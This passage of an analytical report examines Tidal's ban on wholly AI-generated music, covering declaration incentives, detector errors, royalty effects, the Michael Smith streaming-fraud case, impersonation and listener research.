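| 21% | Independent test, Google's Lyria | $3.76 |

These sums are small, but so is the income from a typical generated track, and a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to what the uploader hopes to earn.

### If declared tracks can stay

A service could instead keep declared tracks online, label them and pay for their streams, but remove any wholly AI-generated track that it catches undeclared. If the label drives away 30% of the income, an uploader who declares earns 70 cents from the same track, while one who hides the AI use still earns 10 cents on average. Declaring earns more than hiding, without any further penalty, as long as the share of income lost to the label is smaller than the chance of being caught.

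Spotify and Apple Music have adopted only part of this arrangement. They keep declared tracks but have announced no penalty for failing to declare AI use. If a service responds to undeclared AI use only by adding the missing label, uploaders still have a reason to hide it, because they might avoid the label altogether.

People who upload fully AI-generated music only for money already had a reason to hide AI use before the ban, because Tidal stopped paying for such tracks in July. The ban mostly changes the choice for people who want listeners. Under the July rules, an openly AI-generated act such as Breaking Rust could stay on the service with a badge. From December 9, Tidal could delete the act's music if it declares that the music is fully AI-generated.

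Tidal's ban could also make AI declarations to other services less honest, because someone who hides AI use on a shared upload form to stay on Tidal may mislead Apple and Spotify too. But if the distributor lets uploaders choose where their music goes, many could leave out Tidal, declare AI use truthfully to the other services and lose very little.

### Whether distributors would face a penalty

Distributors have more to lose than uploaders because they deliver to Tidal every day and depend on a contract, while a spammer can abandon an account. Tidal could charge distributors for each banned track or suspend their deliveries, which would give them a reason to check uploaders' answers and close the accounts of those who lie.

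An uploader whose account is closed could lose income from every service, a far larger penalty than losing one track on Tidal. If the account earns $100 elsewhere and an undeclared AI track earns $1 on Tidal, hiding the AI use loses money on average even if the chance of being caught is just over 1%.

It is unclear whether Tidal will impose such penalties. Houghton and Giella report that it has barred distributors from delivering the tracks, but neither mentions a fine. DistroKid doesn't mention one for false answers on its AI credits page either.

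Tidal would also find it hard to cut DistroKid off. According to court filings cited in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026), DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, more than half of everything that service received. Without DistroKid, Tidal would lose a lot of new music by human musicians, who could still release it on Spotify and Apple Music.

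Universal, the largest record company, has more leverage. It sued DistroKid in September 2026, alleging that the distributor let people flood streaming services with AI-generated music and misled the industry about what it delivered (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*). DistroKid denies the allegations. It could face damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, but these would be for copyright infringement, not for false declarations about AI.

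The aftermath shows how pressure on a distributor can hurt honest musicians. In October, Houghton reported that DistroKid users were losing songs without warning, including recordings they said were entirely their own. One musician, McGwire, lost six, including one over an alleged sample from a song released two years after his. DistroKid said it had removed "a very small number" of recordings in response to Universal's claims. These were copyright disputes, but a distributor facing heavy fines over AI might also remove songs before investigating.

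Closing whole accounts would make a detector's mistakes more serious. At a false positive rate of 1%, a musician with 50 human-made tracks has about a 39% chance of having at least one flagged as AI-generated. At Ircam Amplify's claimed rate of 0.02%, the chance is about 1%. Both figures assume that errors on different tracks are independent, though they may cluster by album. A distributor should therefore want more evidence than a single flag before closing an account.

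The uploader's honesty could matter less if AI music generators marked their output. Sound Credit says the European Union's AI Act has, since August 2, 2026, required companies that generate synthetic audio to give it a machine-readable mark. If those marks survive editing, a distributor could check for them before delivery. An uploader who removed a mark would also find it hard to claim they forgot to declare AI use.

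### How often uploaders declare AI

No one appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of AI-generated tracks that suppliers declare. Tidal should be able to calculate one, since it runs its own detector and, according to The Next Web, has expected distributors to flag such music since June. But the figures it published in November count the tracks it detected, without showing how many of them suppliers had already declared.

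Spotify's figure of tens of thousands of AI credits a day allows a rough check on whether suppliers declare AI use. If Spotify received at least 80,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, as Tidal does, and each carried credits for lyrics, vocals, instruments and production, it would receive at least 320,000 AI credits a day. The actual number is below 100,000, and some of those credits belong to songs that people mostly made themselves.

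Full declaration therefore seems uncommon, even on a service that doesn't punish it. The calculation can't show how many uploaders declare nothing, because some may add only one credit to a track, and many distributors could not yet send credits.

Better data may come from the courts. In October, Universal and Sony asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid disclose how many tracks its AI detection software analysed each month, how many it flagged and what those songs earned. Houghton explains that the companies want the figures for their case against Suno, to show that its output harms the market for human musicians. DistroKid said it would continue to cooperate with the legal process. If it also disclosed how many of the flagged tracks had been declared as AI, outsiders could estimate how often uploaders declare AI use at the distributor that seems to handle most of this music.

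From December 9, Tidal could publish separate counts of the tracks it rejects for AI use declared in their metadata and the tracks that only its detector catches. A low share of declared tracks would not prove that most uploaders lie, because honest uploaders may stop sending AI-generated music to Tidal and distributors may withhold tracks declared as AI-generated. The tracks that still arrive would then come mostly from people who hide how they made them.

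## Who loses when tracks that almost nobody plays are uploaded

Tidal justifies the ban by saying that almost nobody plays wholly AI-generated tracks and that these tracks harm musicians, but the two claims are hard to reconcile. The 96% of these tracks that had no plays in three months can't have earned any royalties in that time, though they could still make other music harder to find or appear on a real singer's page. The remaining 4% could do more damage, because people or bots did play them.

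### AI's share of listening

Several streaming services have published figures on how much AI-generated music people play, but each measures something different.

| Service | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Less than 0.5% of listening | A share of all listening, possibly including bots |
| Deezer | 1% to 3% of streams, with up to 85% of those fraudulent in 2025 | A share of all streams, including those by bots |
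| Tencent Music | More than 1 billion plays | A running total for songs made with Tencent's own AI tool |
| Spotify | No public figure found | – |
| Tidal | No plays in three months for 96% of tagged tracks | A share of tracks, not of listening |

Bots may account for most of the difference between Apple's figure, which Barmack gives, and Deezer's, which Boles gives. If 85% of the AI streams on Deezer are fraudulent, the other 15% make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, which is consistent with Apple's figure. However, 85% was the highest share of fraud that Deezer found in 2025, so the share of real listening could be higher.

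Barmack contrasts Apple's 0.5% with the roughly one third of monthly uploads that are AI-generated, and concludes that nobody seems very interested in the music. The comparison may understate how popular AI-generated music is, because uploads include only new tracks, while listening covers the whole catalogue, including decades of famous records. New songs by unknown human musicians probably get few plays too. A fairer comparison would be between the plays of AI-generated tracks and those of other tracks uploaded in the same month, but none of these services appears to have published those figures.

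Tencent's total comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *从"好歌难产"到"噪音过载" AI重塑音乐产业链隐忧浮现* (2026). People have made more than 26 million songs with Tencent's tool, so the average is about 38 plays per song. The average doesn't show how many songs were never played, and calculating their share of listening would require Tencent's total streams.

The trade site Digital Music News advertised a comparison of these disclosures alongside *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026). According to the advertisement, which gives no numbers, consumption is largely similar at Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify.

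The Velvet Sundown's audience on Spotify suggests how unevenly people play AI-generated music. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* reports that the act passed 850,000 monthly listeners within a few months of its creation in June 2025. That is about 0.1% of Spotify's users, but far more than most human bands ever reach.

### What these plays cost other artists

Suppose a service has a monthly royalty pool of $1 million and 100 million streams, so each stream earns one cent. The table shows what happens if fully AI-generated tracks get 0.5% of the streams (the upper limit of Apple's figure) or 3% (the top of Deezer's range).

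| | AI tracks get 0.5% of streams | AI tracks get 3% of streams |
|---|---|---|
| Streams of AI tracks | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Paid to AI tracks, if the service pays for them | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Left for all other artists | $995,000 | $970,000 |
| Total for other artists, if the service excludes AI tracks | $1 million | $1 million |
| A musician's income from 100,000 streams, with AI tracks paid | $1,000 | $1,000 |
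| The same musician's income, with AI tracks excluded | $1,005 | $1,031 |

Excluding the AI plays gives the other artists the whole pool, so deleting the tracks can't give them more. But if the service kept what the AI tracks would have earned, other artists would gain nothing from the exclusion.

Tidal's July rule should therefore have ended this loss, at least for the tracks its detector recognised. How much money the rule moved is unknown. Tidal told 404 Media in June that it didn't "have numbers to share just yet", and the November reports by Boles, Houghton and Landymore don't give any.

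The calculation covers only the pool for recordings. Services also pay songwriters from a separate pool, which works in much the same way. Tidal's royalty rule applies to recordings, not compositions, so it's unclear whether the songwriting payments stopped too. Deleting a track would end both kinds of payment, since a track that isn't on the service has no plays to report.

Deletion could also change which artists get the money. Suppose all 3 million AI plays in the example are of sleep music, and human pianists get another 2 million plays in the same genre. If the service excludes the AI tracks from royalties, it divides the $30,000 among all other artists in proportion to their streams, and the pianists receive about $600. If it deletes the tracks and the listeners switch to the pianists, the pianists gain the full $30,000.

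That is an extreme case, but AI-generated music probably competes more in some genres than in others. Wang Xuan, who heads a composition department at the Communication University of China, told 凤凰网 that AI most easily replaces functional music, such as backgrounds for short videos and cheap music for games. Musicians who make such music could lose far more than the averages in the table suggest.

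However, only human listeners can switch to a pianist when AI tracks are deleted. If bots made 85% of the 3 million plays, deleting the AI tracks would bring the pianists about $4,500 more than excluding those tracks would. A service could also achieve much of this gain by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations, if most people who want music to fall asleep to play whatever the service suggests.

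### Why a fraudster needs so many tracks

The best-documented case of fraud with AI-generated music is that of Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina. Federal prosecutors described his method in the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024).

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music and other services, up to 10,000 at a time. He chose family plans because they cost less per user, and paid with debit cards in false names. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs continuously, while private networks hid that all the accounts belonged to one person.

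In October 2017, Smith estimated that his 1,040 accounts could earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each account could play about 636 songs a day, for a daily total of 661,440 streams at half a cent each.

If Smith had directed all those streams at ten songs, each would have received about 66,000 plays a day, and the services would soon have noticed unknown songs getting that many plays. Spread over 100,000 songs, the same streams come to fewer than seven plays per song a day, which earns the same royalties without drawing attention to any one song. Smith wrote to a partner in 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

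Smith therefore needed far more songs than he could record. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. In 2018 he turned to the head of an AI music company, who later agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. Smith gave the songs random titles and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible".

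By June 2019 the scheme was earning about $110,000 a month. In one month of 2023, the bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Smith boasted in February 2024 that his music had generated more than 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, which works out to about 0.3 cents per stream.

Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with wire fraud conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering. Each charge carried up to 20 years in prison (NewsNation, *AI music producer accused of bilking music streamers for millions*). According to the indictment, he took in more than $10 million. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carried a maximum sentence of five years, and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, 2026, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million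 AI Streaming Fraud Case*). Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*).

Prosecutors had wanted Smith to serve nearly four years in prison. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that Smith's lawyers argued he should avoid prison, partly because the scheme had barely affected any artists or songwriters. The prosecution and music industry groups disputed this.

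Smith took $8 million through streaming fraud, or about $1.2 million a year. That is roughly 0.01% of the $10 billion that Spotify alone paid out in 2024, so a musician who earned $10,000 a year from streaming would have lost about a dollar a year to him. But the money still belonged to other people, and Smith was only one fraudster. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people are more likely to commit this kind of fraud because they see little legal risk in it.

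The case also shows why services can't rely only on detecting suspicious plays. A distributor warned Smith about one song in March 2018 and told him in October that it planned to remove all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud the following year. He denied everything, and the scheme continued until 2024. An audio detector could have flagged his tracks before a bot played them, provided it recognised the generator.

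Tidal can use such a detector to withhold royalties or to delete tracks. Once Tidal refuses to pay for a track, nobody can earn royalties there by having bots play it, so deleting it does nothing more to prevent fraud. A track the detector misses can still earn royalties under either policy. Neither policy stops someone from using bots to play music made by people, as Smith did at first.

Some of the tracks that nobody plays on Tidal may still be part of a fraud in which bots play them on another service that pays royalties. Tidal's ban would remove them from Tidal but would not stop the fraud.

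### Whether unplayed tracks hide other music

There is very little evidence for Tidal's claim that AI-generated tracks bury other artists, and most of it is about how many songs are released. Li Qiangjun, a manager at the Chinese record company iFlytek Music, estimated that more than twice as many songs were released each day in June 2026 as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. That makes it plausible that new artists are harder to find, but the estimate doesn't measure what listeners see.

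The other evidence is complaints about recommendations. Lee was upset to find AI-generated music in a playlist, and Landymore calls its presence in Spotify's recommendations "a persistent problem". In the title of an article for the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), *日推里塞满AI音乐，冒犯了谁的听歌自由？*, Li Wenjie describes daily recommendations in China as stuffed with AI music. None of the three measures how often this happens.

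These complaints are also about tracks that a service played or suggested to someone. If Tidal had regularly played the tagged tracks to subscribers through its recommendations, far more than 4% of those tracks would have been streamed.

AI-generated tracks with no recorded streams could still have taken places in Tidal's recommendations from human musicians. Streaming services commonly count a stream only after about 30 seconds, so a track that Tidal recommended and listeners quickly skipped might appear in its figures as unplayed. Tidal could check whether this happened often by counting how many times its app started each track, as well as how many times listeners played it long enough to count as a stream.

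Unplayed tracks could more easily clutter a list of new releases or search results, where people see titles without playing them. But an unfiltered list of new music would be too long to use even without AI-generated tracks. Tidal receives about 190,000 tracks a day, and playing five seconds of each would take 11 days, or more than six without the AI-generated ones.

An unknown singer would still compete with about 110,000 other new tracks a day even if Tidal removed every AI-generated one. She depends on an editor, a recommendation system or her own promotion to reach listeners. The ban might help her if Tidal's editors have been sorting through AI-generated submissions by hand, but Tidal has not said that they have.

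The harm in search depends on how Tidal ranks results. If it puts popular tracks first, a song that nobody has played will usually appear far below the one the listener wanted. It could still rank highly in a search for an unusual title, or if it uses the name of a well-known artist or song.

Labelling tracks as AI-generated does almost nothing to reduce crowding in search results and new-release lists, because a labelled track takes up as much space as any other. Withholding royalties does almost nothing about it either. Hiding the tracks from search and new-release lists would work as well as deleting them.

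### Tracks under a real artist's name

An impostor's track can do harm with few plays or none. If a fake song appears on a band's page, fans may think the band made it and has started using AI, or that its new music is bad. The uploader also reaches the band's audience without having to find their own.

Futurism, the news site that published Landymore's article, has reported two cases of AI-generated music on Spotify. A song appeared on the page of a Bon Iver side project. Imitations of King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard's songs appeared after the band withdrew its music from Spotify in protest.

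Tidal's best evidence is its own count of more than 65,000 removals for suspected artist-name impersonation. Tidal has not published a list of the artists or said how many removals were mistakes. Some of the tracks may have belonged to lesser-known artists who happened to share a better-known artist's name.

Withholding royalties removes the financial reward for impersonating artists on Tidal, but not every impostor wants royalties there. Some may earn money on other services, and others may want attention or find impersonation funny.

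A rule against impersonation covers more kinds of fakes than Tidal's ban, which doesn't apply when someone sings in imitation of a star, puts a cloned voice over real instruments or uploads an old recording under the wrong name.

Tracks that break an impersonation rule are hard to find. Spotify's Artist Profile Protection tool now lets artists approve or reject releases before they appear under their names. Bushey (2026) also reports in *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music* that Apple Music and YouTube Music have similar tools. For artists who use it, Spotify's tool is better protection than Tidal's ban because it works no matter how the impostor made the track.

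But an approval tool requires the artist to take part. A singer who has died can't reject a release, and a band that has left a service may no longer check its page there. The tool also may not help against an imitation under a slightly different name, because the service won't connect that name to the real artist.

Tidal's ban works better in these cases, because its detector doesn't have to identify the artist a track imitates. The ban could stop both kinds of fake that Futurism reported if the recordings contained no human parts and the detector detected them.

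No one can say how many fakes the ban will catch that Tidal's existing checks miss. The 27 million tagged tracks could include a few thousand such fakes, or many more. Tidal could estimate the number by examining a random sample of the tagged tracks before deleting them.

### Storage and processing

Storing one copy of the 29 million tracks would cost Tidal only about $12,000 a month by a rough estimate, though Houghton complains of "wasted server space and infrastructure cost". Refusing another 85,000 tracks a day for a year would avoid roughly another $12,000 a month.

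Tidal pays these costs first, not musicians. Services generally set royalty pools as a percentage of revenue, so a larger storage bill doesn't reduce the pool. The bill could still hurt musicians if it forced Tidal to raise prices and lose subscribers, but $12,000 a month is unlikely to do that.

Processing a track may cost more than storing it. Because of the ban, Tidal doesn't have to convert rejected tracks into several formats or index them, but it will still have to pay for detection unless distributors stop sending these tracks.

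These costs could grow quickly. Suno's users generate more than 7 million songs a day, according to 凤凰网, and only about 1% of that number reach Tidal. If the share rose to 10%, Tidal would receive about 700,000 Suno tracks a day, more than three times the total number of tracks it receives now. It would then have a much stronger financial reason to refuse them, though limiting uploads or charging a delivery fee could also reduce the cost.

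### Which harms call for deletion

The table compares deletion with the other measures a service could take against tracks that the detector recognises. Neither deletion nor non-payment affects tracks that it misses.

| Harm | Who bears it | What can reduce it without deletion | What deletion adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost royalties | All other artists, mostly by small amounts | Non-payment | Possibly more plays for musicians in genres where AI is popular |
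| Fraud | All other artists | Non-payment | Nothing more on the same service |
| Crowded lists and search results | New artists and people looking for them | Hiding the tracks | Little, if the service hides them from everyone |
| Impersonation | The imitated artist and their fans | Name checks and approval by artists | Fakes that those checks miss |
| Storage and processing | The service | Upload limits or fees | A saving, probably small at present |

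Impersonation is the best reason for Tidal to delete tracks that nobody plays. A fake song can cause harm without a large audience, and labeling it or withholding its royalties does not remove it from the singer's page. But Tidal would delete millions of tracks that imitate nobody to catch an unknown number of fakes. It could instead hide all wholly AI-generated tracks from artist pages, search and recommendations until the uploader proved that the artist name was their own. This would let Breaking Rust stay on the service under its own name but stop an impostor from using a dead singer's name.

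## What listeners want and what they can hear

Tidal has defended its treatment of AI-generated music partly by citing what its subscribers say and play. Pollsters and psychologists have studied listeners' views in more detail, but their results are hard to use for or against a ban because people's survey answers often differ from what they can hear and what they enjoy.

### What people tell pollsters

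The largest surveys come from Deezer, which paid the polling company Ipsos to question 9,000 people in October 2025 and another 9,000 in 2026. Both surveys covered the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The table compares the answers Wendel published for Deezer in 2025 with those Wendel announced on November 17, 2026.

| Answer | Who was asked | 2025 | 2026 |
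|---|---|---|---|
| Services should clearly label wholly AI-generated music | Everyone | 80% | 80%, for a statement that also covered AI-assisted music |
| It threatens musicians' livelihoods | Everyone | 70% | 69% |
| I want to know when a service recommends it | Streaming users | 73% | 72% |
| I would like to filter it out | Streaming users | 45% | 41% |
| I would listen to it at least once, out of curiosity | Streaming users | 66% | 61% |

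In the 2025 survey results that Deezer published, nearly twice as many people wanted AI-generated music to be labeled as wanted a filter for it. The published results include no question about removing the music, so they can't show whether listeners would support a ban. The closest question was about the filter, which fewer than half of streaming users wanted.

Most respondents in 2026 wanted labels on AI-assisted music too, but Tidal has labelled only wholly AI-generated recordings, and it is about to delete those.

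Deezer has a policy to defend. It labels AI-generated music, sells a detector and had promised subscribers a filter a month before it published the second survey. Ipsos carried out the work, so there is no particular reason to doubt the counts, but Deezer had an interest in which questions Ipsos asked. Agreeing that a service should label something also involves no trade-off. A question that made people choose between a label, a filter and a ban would have been more useful.

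Answers to hypothetical questions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In 2025, 40% of streaming users said they would skip wholly AI-generated music without listening, while 66% said they would listen at least once. Those figures total 106%, so at least 6% gave both answers.

Other surveys found similar unease. The data company Luminate, which doesn't run a streaming service, found that more people felt uncomfortable than comfortable with AI in music, and that they viewed fully generated music more negatively than partial use. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that opinion worsened between May and November, though about a third of respondents were indifferent. In the Netherlands, the research firm GfK surveyed 2,000 people aged 13 and over for NVPI, a music industry body. NL Times' *Majority in Netherlands want labels for AI-generated music* (2026)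 reports that 78% considered it important that a real person made the music, up from 71% a year earlier, and that more than three quarters wanted labels. NVPI has an interest in the result because AI-generated music competes with its members' music.

Opinion also varies a lot by country. In the second Deezer survey, 61% of Brazilians called AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% of all respondents. In the United States the share was 37%, down 17 points in a year. Tidal has published no comparable survey of its own subscribers.

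### Telling the music apart

In the 2025 survey, Ipsos also played everyone three tracks and asked which were fully AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% failed, and the press repeated the figure widely. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock; two were AI-generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

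If people had judged each track by tossing a coin, 12.5% would have got all three right. Only 3% did, so the respondents did worse than chance. Perhaps the two AI tracks were unusually convincing, or the recording from 1970 sounded odd to people used to modern production. Either way, the test is better evidence about those three tracks than about AI-generated music in general.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test with no streaming service involved. They took AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit and human songs from a collection that predates Suno. Each listener heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song. For each pair, they could pick either song, both or neither as AI-generated, or say they couldn't tell. The researchers analysed 1,232 answers from 308 people.

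When listeners tried to pick the AI-generated song from a randomly matched pair, they were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were of the same genre and sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. An artificial voice is apparently easier to notice beside a similar human one. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music programs did better.

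Those percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which the listener didn't pick just one song. With those included, only about a third of answers were correct. Streaming subscribers have a harder task, because they don't hear songs in matched pairs and nobody has told them to listen for AI. The Suno songs dated from February 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to recognise.

Musical training may not help listeners much in identifying AI music when they can hear little except the tune. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, tested 71 musically trained people on 18 melodies and found only a very small link between who or what had composed a melody and what the listeners guessed.

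Many people therefore have AI-generated music in their playlists without knowing it. In the second Deezer survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none, while Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of 57% of its new subscribers. Wendel presents this as a gap between belief and fact, and it probably is one, but the two figures describe different people, and one track among thousands was enough to include a subscriber in the 57%.

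Listeners may care whether music is AI-generated even if they can't hear the difference, just as someone may refuse eggs from caged hens even if they taste the same as other eggs. In the 2025 survey, 52% of respondents felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell the difference. If listeners can't tell by ear, they need a label or a ban to act on their preference.

### How an AI label changes people's ratings

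Researchers can test whether people dislike the sound of AI-generated music or only the idea of it by playing the same recording to different people and changing what they say about its origin. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners, including several of this kind. Crediting music to AI often but not always lowered people's ratings. The effect was clearer for classical than for electronic music, and in one study of 64 people who heard AI-generated pop songs, the label had no general negative effect.

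*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reports how 178 people rated AI-generated tracks from one to five. Tracks presented as film soundtracks scored 3.18 on average, while the same tracks presented as AI-generated scored 2.88. The difference shrank to about 0.2 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for personal characteristics, including people's attitudes to AI. The generator mattered more, with Suno's tracks scoring about 0.6 higher than those from a rival program, Stable Audio.

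A larger experiment found no clear effect. Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, told 400 people that songs came from either a human musician or an AI model. Those told the songs came from AI liked them about four points less on a 100-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Stories about bad behaviour by the musician or the AI model had a clearer effect, with those about a human musician lowering liking by about eight points.

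The label mattered most in an experiment on calming music. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) reports that 152 people chose between a Suno track and one by a human composer. When the labels were correct, 41% preferred the Suno track, compared with 72% when the labels were swapped and 69% when there were none. Nearly all of those who preferred it without labels thought a human had composed it. People who strongly opposed AI in music still preferred the AI-generated tracks two thirds of the time. However, the experiment used only one calming track from each source, and the human one came from a wellness music company that employs one of the authors.

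Labels can affect what listeners imagine as well as how much they like the music. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, found that people imagined fewer and less engaging stories while listening to music credited to AI, whether or not AI had actually made it.

An AI label may therefore make people enjoy music less as well as trust it less, which is one more reason to worry about false positives, such as a pianist's album labelled as AI by mistake. But when the label is correct, the lower rating isn't necessarily a bias that services should try to remove. A listener who values a song partly because he believes a woman wrote it about her own divorce has a good reason to like it less when he learns that AI generated it.

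In these experiments, people listen before they judge, whereas on a streaming service a label may put them off before they hear the song. In a study by Edelblum and Poe, as described by He and Sun, people's stated resistance to AI-generated songs weakened once they had heard them, though some remained reluctant to endorse the music.

### How much other music goes unplayed

According to Tidal, 96% of tracks tagged as AI-generated had no plays in three months. Listeners may have seen the label and avoided these tracks, or they may never have come across them. The figure can't show that people disliked the sound, because nobody played these tracks.

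No one seems to have published a separate figure for music made by people, which would be the obvious comparison. The nearest substitute is Luminate's *2025 Year End Music Report* (2026), which counts plays across the streaming services. Of 253 million tracks, 120.5 million, or 48%, had fewer than ten streams in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. Hypebot describes the same group as having "zero to 10 streams", so it includes tracks with none.

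Luminate's total includes AI-generated tracks, but they can't account for most of the tracks that are barely played. Deezer had tagged 13.4 million AI-generated tracks by late January 2026. Even if Luminate counted all of these and every one had fewer than ten streams, 107 million of the other 240 million tracks, or about 45%, would still be barely played. If the true number of AI-generated tracks were twice as high, the share would be about 41%.

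Tidal's test is also much easier to fail than Luminate's. A track with nine streams a year across all services will probably have none on Tidal in any three months. The next table estimates how often that would happen if Tidal had an illustrative 1% of all streams. A track with N streams a year would then average N × 0.01 ÷ 4 plays on Tidal in three months. If plays arrive at random, the chance of no plays is e^(−average). The last column uses the highest number of streams in each range, so it gives the lowest chance for that range.

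| Streams in 2025, all services | Share of all tracks | Chance of no plays on Tidal in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 48% | At least 98% |
| 10 to 99 | 25% | At least 78% |
| 100 to 999 | 15% | At least 8% |
| 1,000 or more | 12% | Close to zero for popular tracks |

Together, these rows imply that at least two thirds of all tracks would go unplayed on Tidal in three months. If Tidal's share of streams is below 1%, even more would.

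On these assumptions, up to a third of all tracks would have at least one play, compared with 4% of the tagged ones. Some of the gap may reflect listeners' dislike, but the tagged tracks are also mostly recent work by unknown artists, and subscribers could switch them off.

AI-generated music accounts for a small share of streams on the services that publish the figure, which is better evidence of weak demand than a count of unplayed tracks. Barmack suggests demand is weak because fans fall in love with artists as well as songs. An uploader with thousands of songs under invented names gives listeners no artist to follow. The few AI acts with a name and a story have done better. DW reports that one of them, Breaking Rust, reached number one on a Billboard country chart.

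### The argument from choice

Since listeners disagree, a service could let each of them decide. If it labels AI-generated music and offers an off switch, people who object can avoid whatever the detector catches, and people who are curious can keep listening. A ban gives those who object no further protection and takes the music away from those who are curious. Tidal introduced a switch of this kind in the summer. A petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Require music services to label AI-generated songs & an “AI-music off” setting*, asked for both on every service in the country. Parliament rejected it only because a similar petition already existed.

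Supporters of the ban can reply that people choose services as well as songs. Someone who enjoys AI-generated music can subscribe to Spotify, Apple Music or Deezer, which all still carry it. Before November, someone who wanted a large subscription catalogue without it had almost no options. CMS says music platforms are splitting into those that ban the music and those that label it. A market with both arguably offers more choice than one in which every service has the same switch.

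Changing services is inconvenient, though. A Tidal subscriber who loses three favourite songs must rebuild her playlists elsewhere, pay for a second subscription or do without the songs. Tidal also promised in June to let listeners choose.

Some subscribers want a catalogue they don't have to check, rather than having to choose song by song or find a switch in the settings. A vegetarian may likewise prefer a vegetarian restaurant to one that labels its vegetarian dishes. The Dutch survey suggests that many people might value such a catalogue. But Tidal relies largely on the same detector for the ban as it did for the switch, so tracks the detector misses will still reach these subscribers. The ban saves them some effort but doesn't make them much more certain of avoiding AI-generated music, and it may make them less careful.

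The argument from choice also depends on people caring only about what they hear themselves. In both Deezer surveys, about seven in ten respondents thought that wholly AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods. People with that concern might want the music removed from other people's playlists too, which an off switch in their own app wouldn't do. Refusing to pay royalties on the tracks addresses part of the concern, since 69% of respondents in 2025 wanted lower payouts for such music, but it doesn't help musicians whose listeners switch to generated music.

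The argument that listeners can go elsewhere is strongest while Tidal is small and few other services ban fully AI-generated music. If Spotify and Apple Music adopted similar bans, people who like these songs would have few places left to play them alongside other music. The bans would then limit the choices of far more people than Tidal's subscribers.
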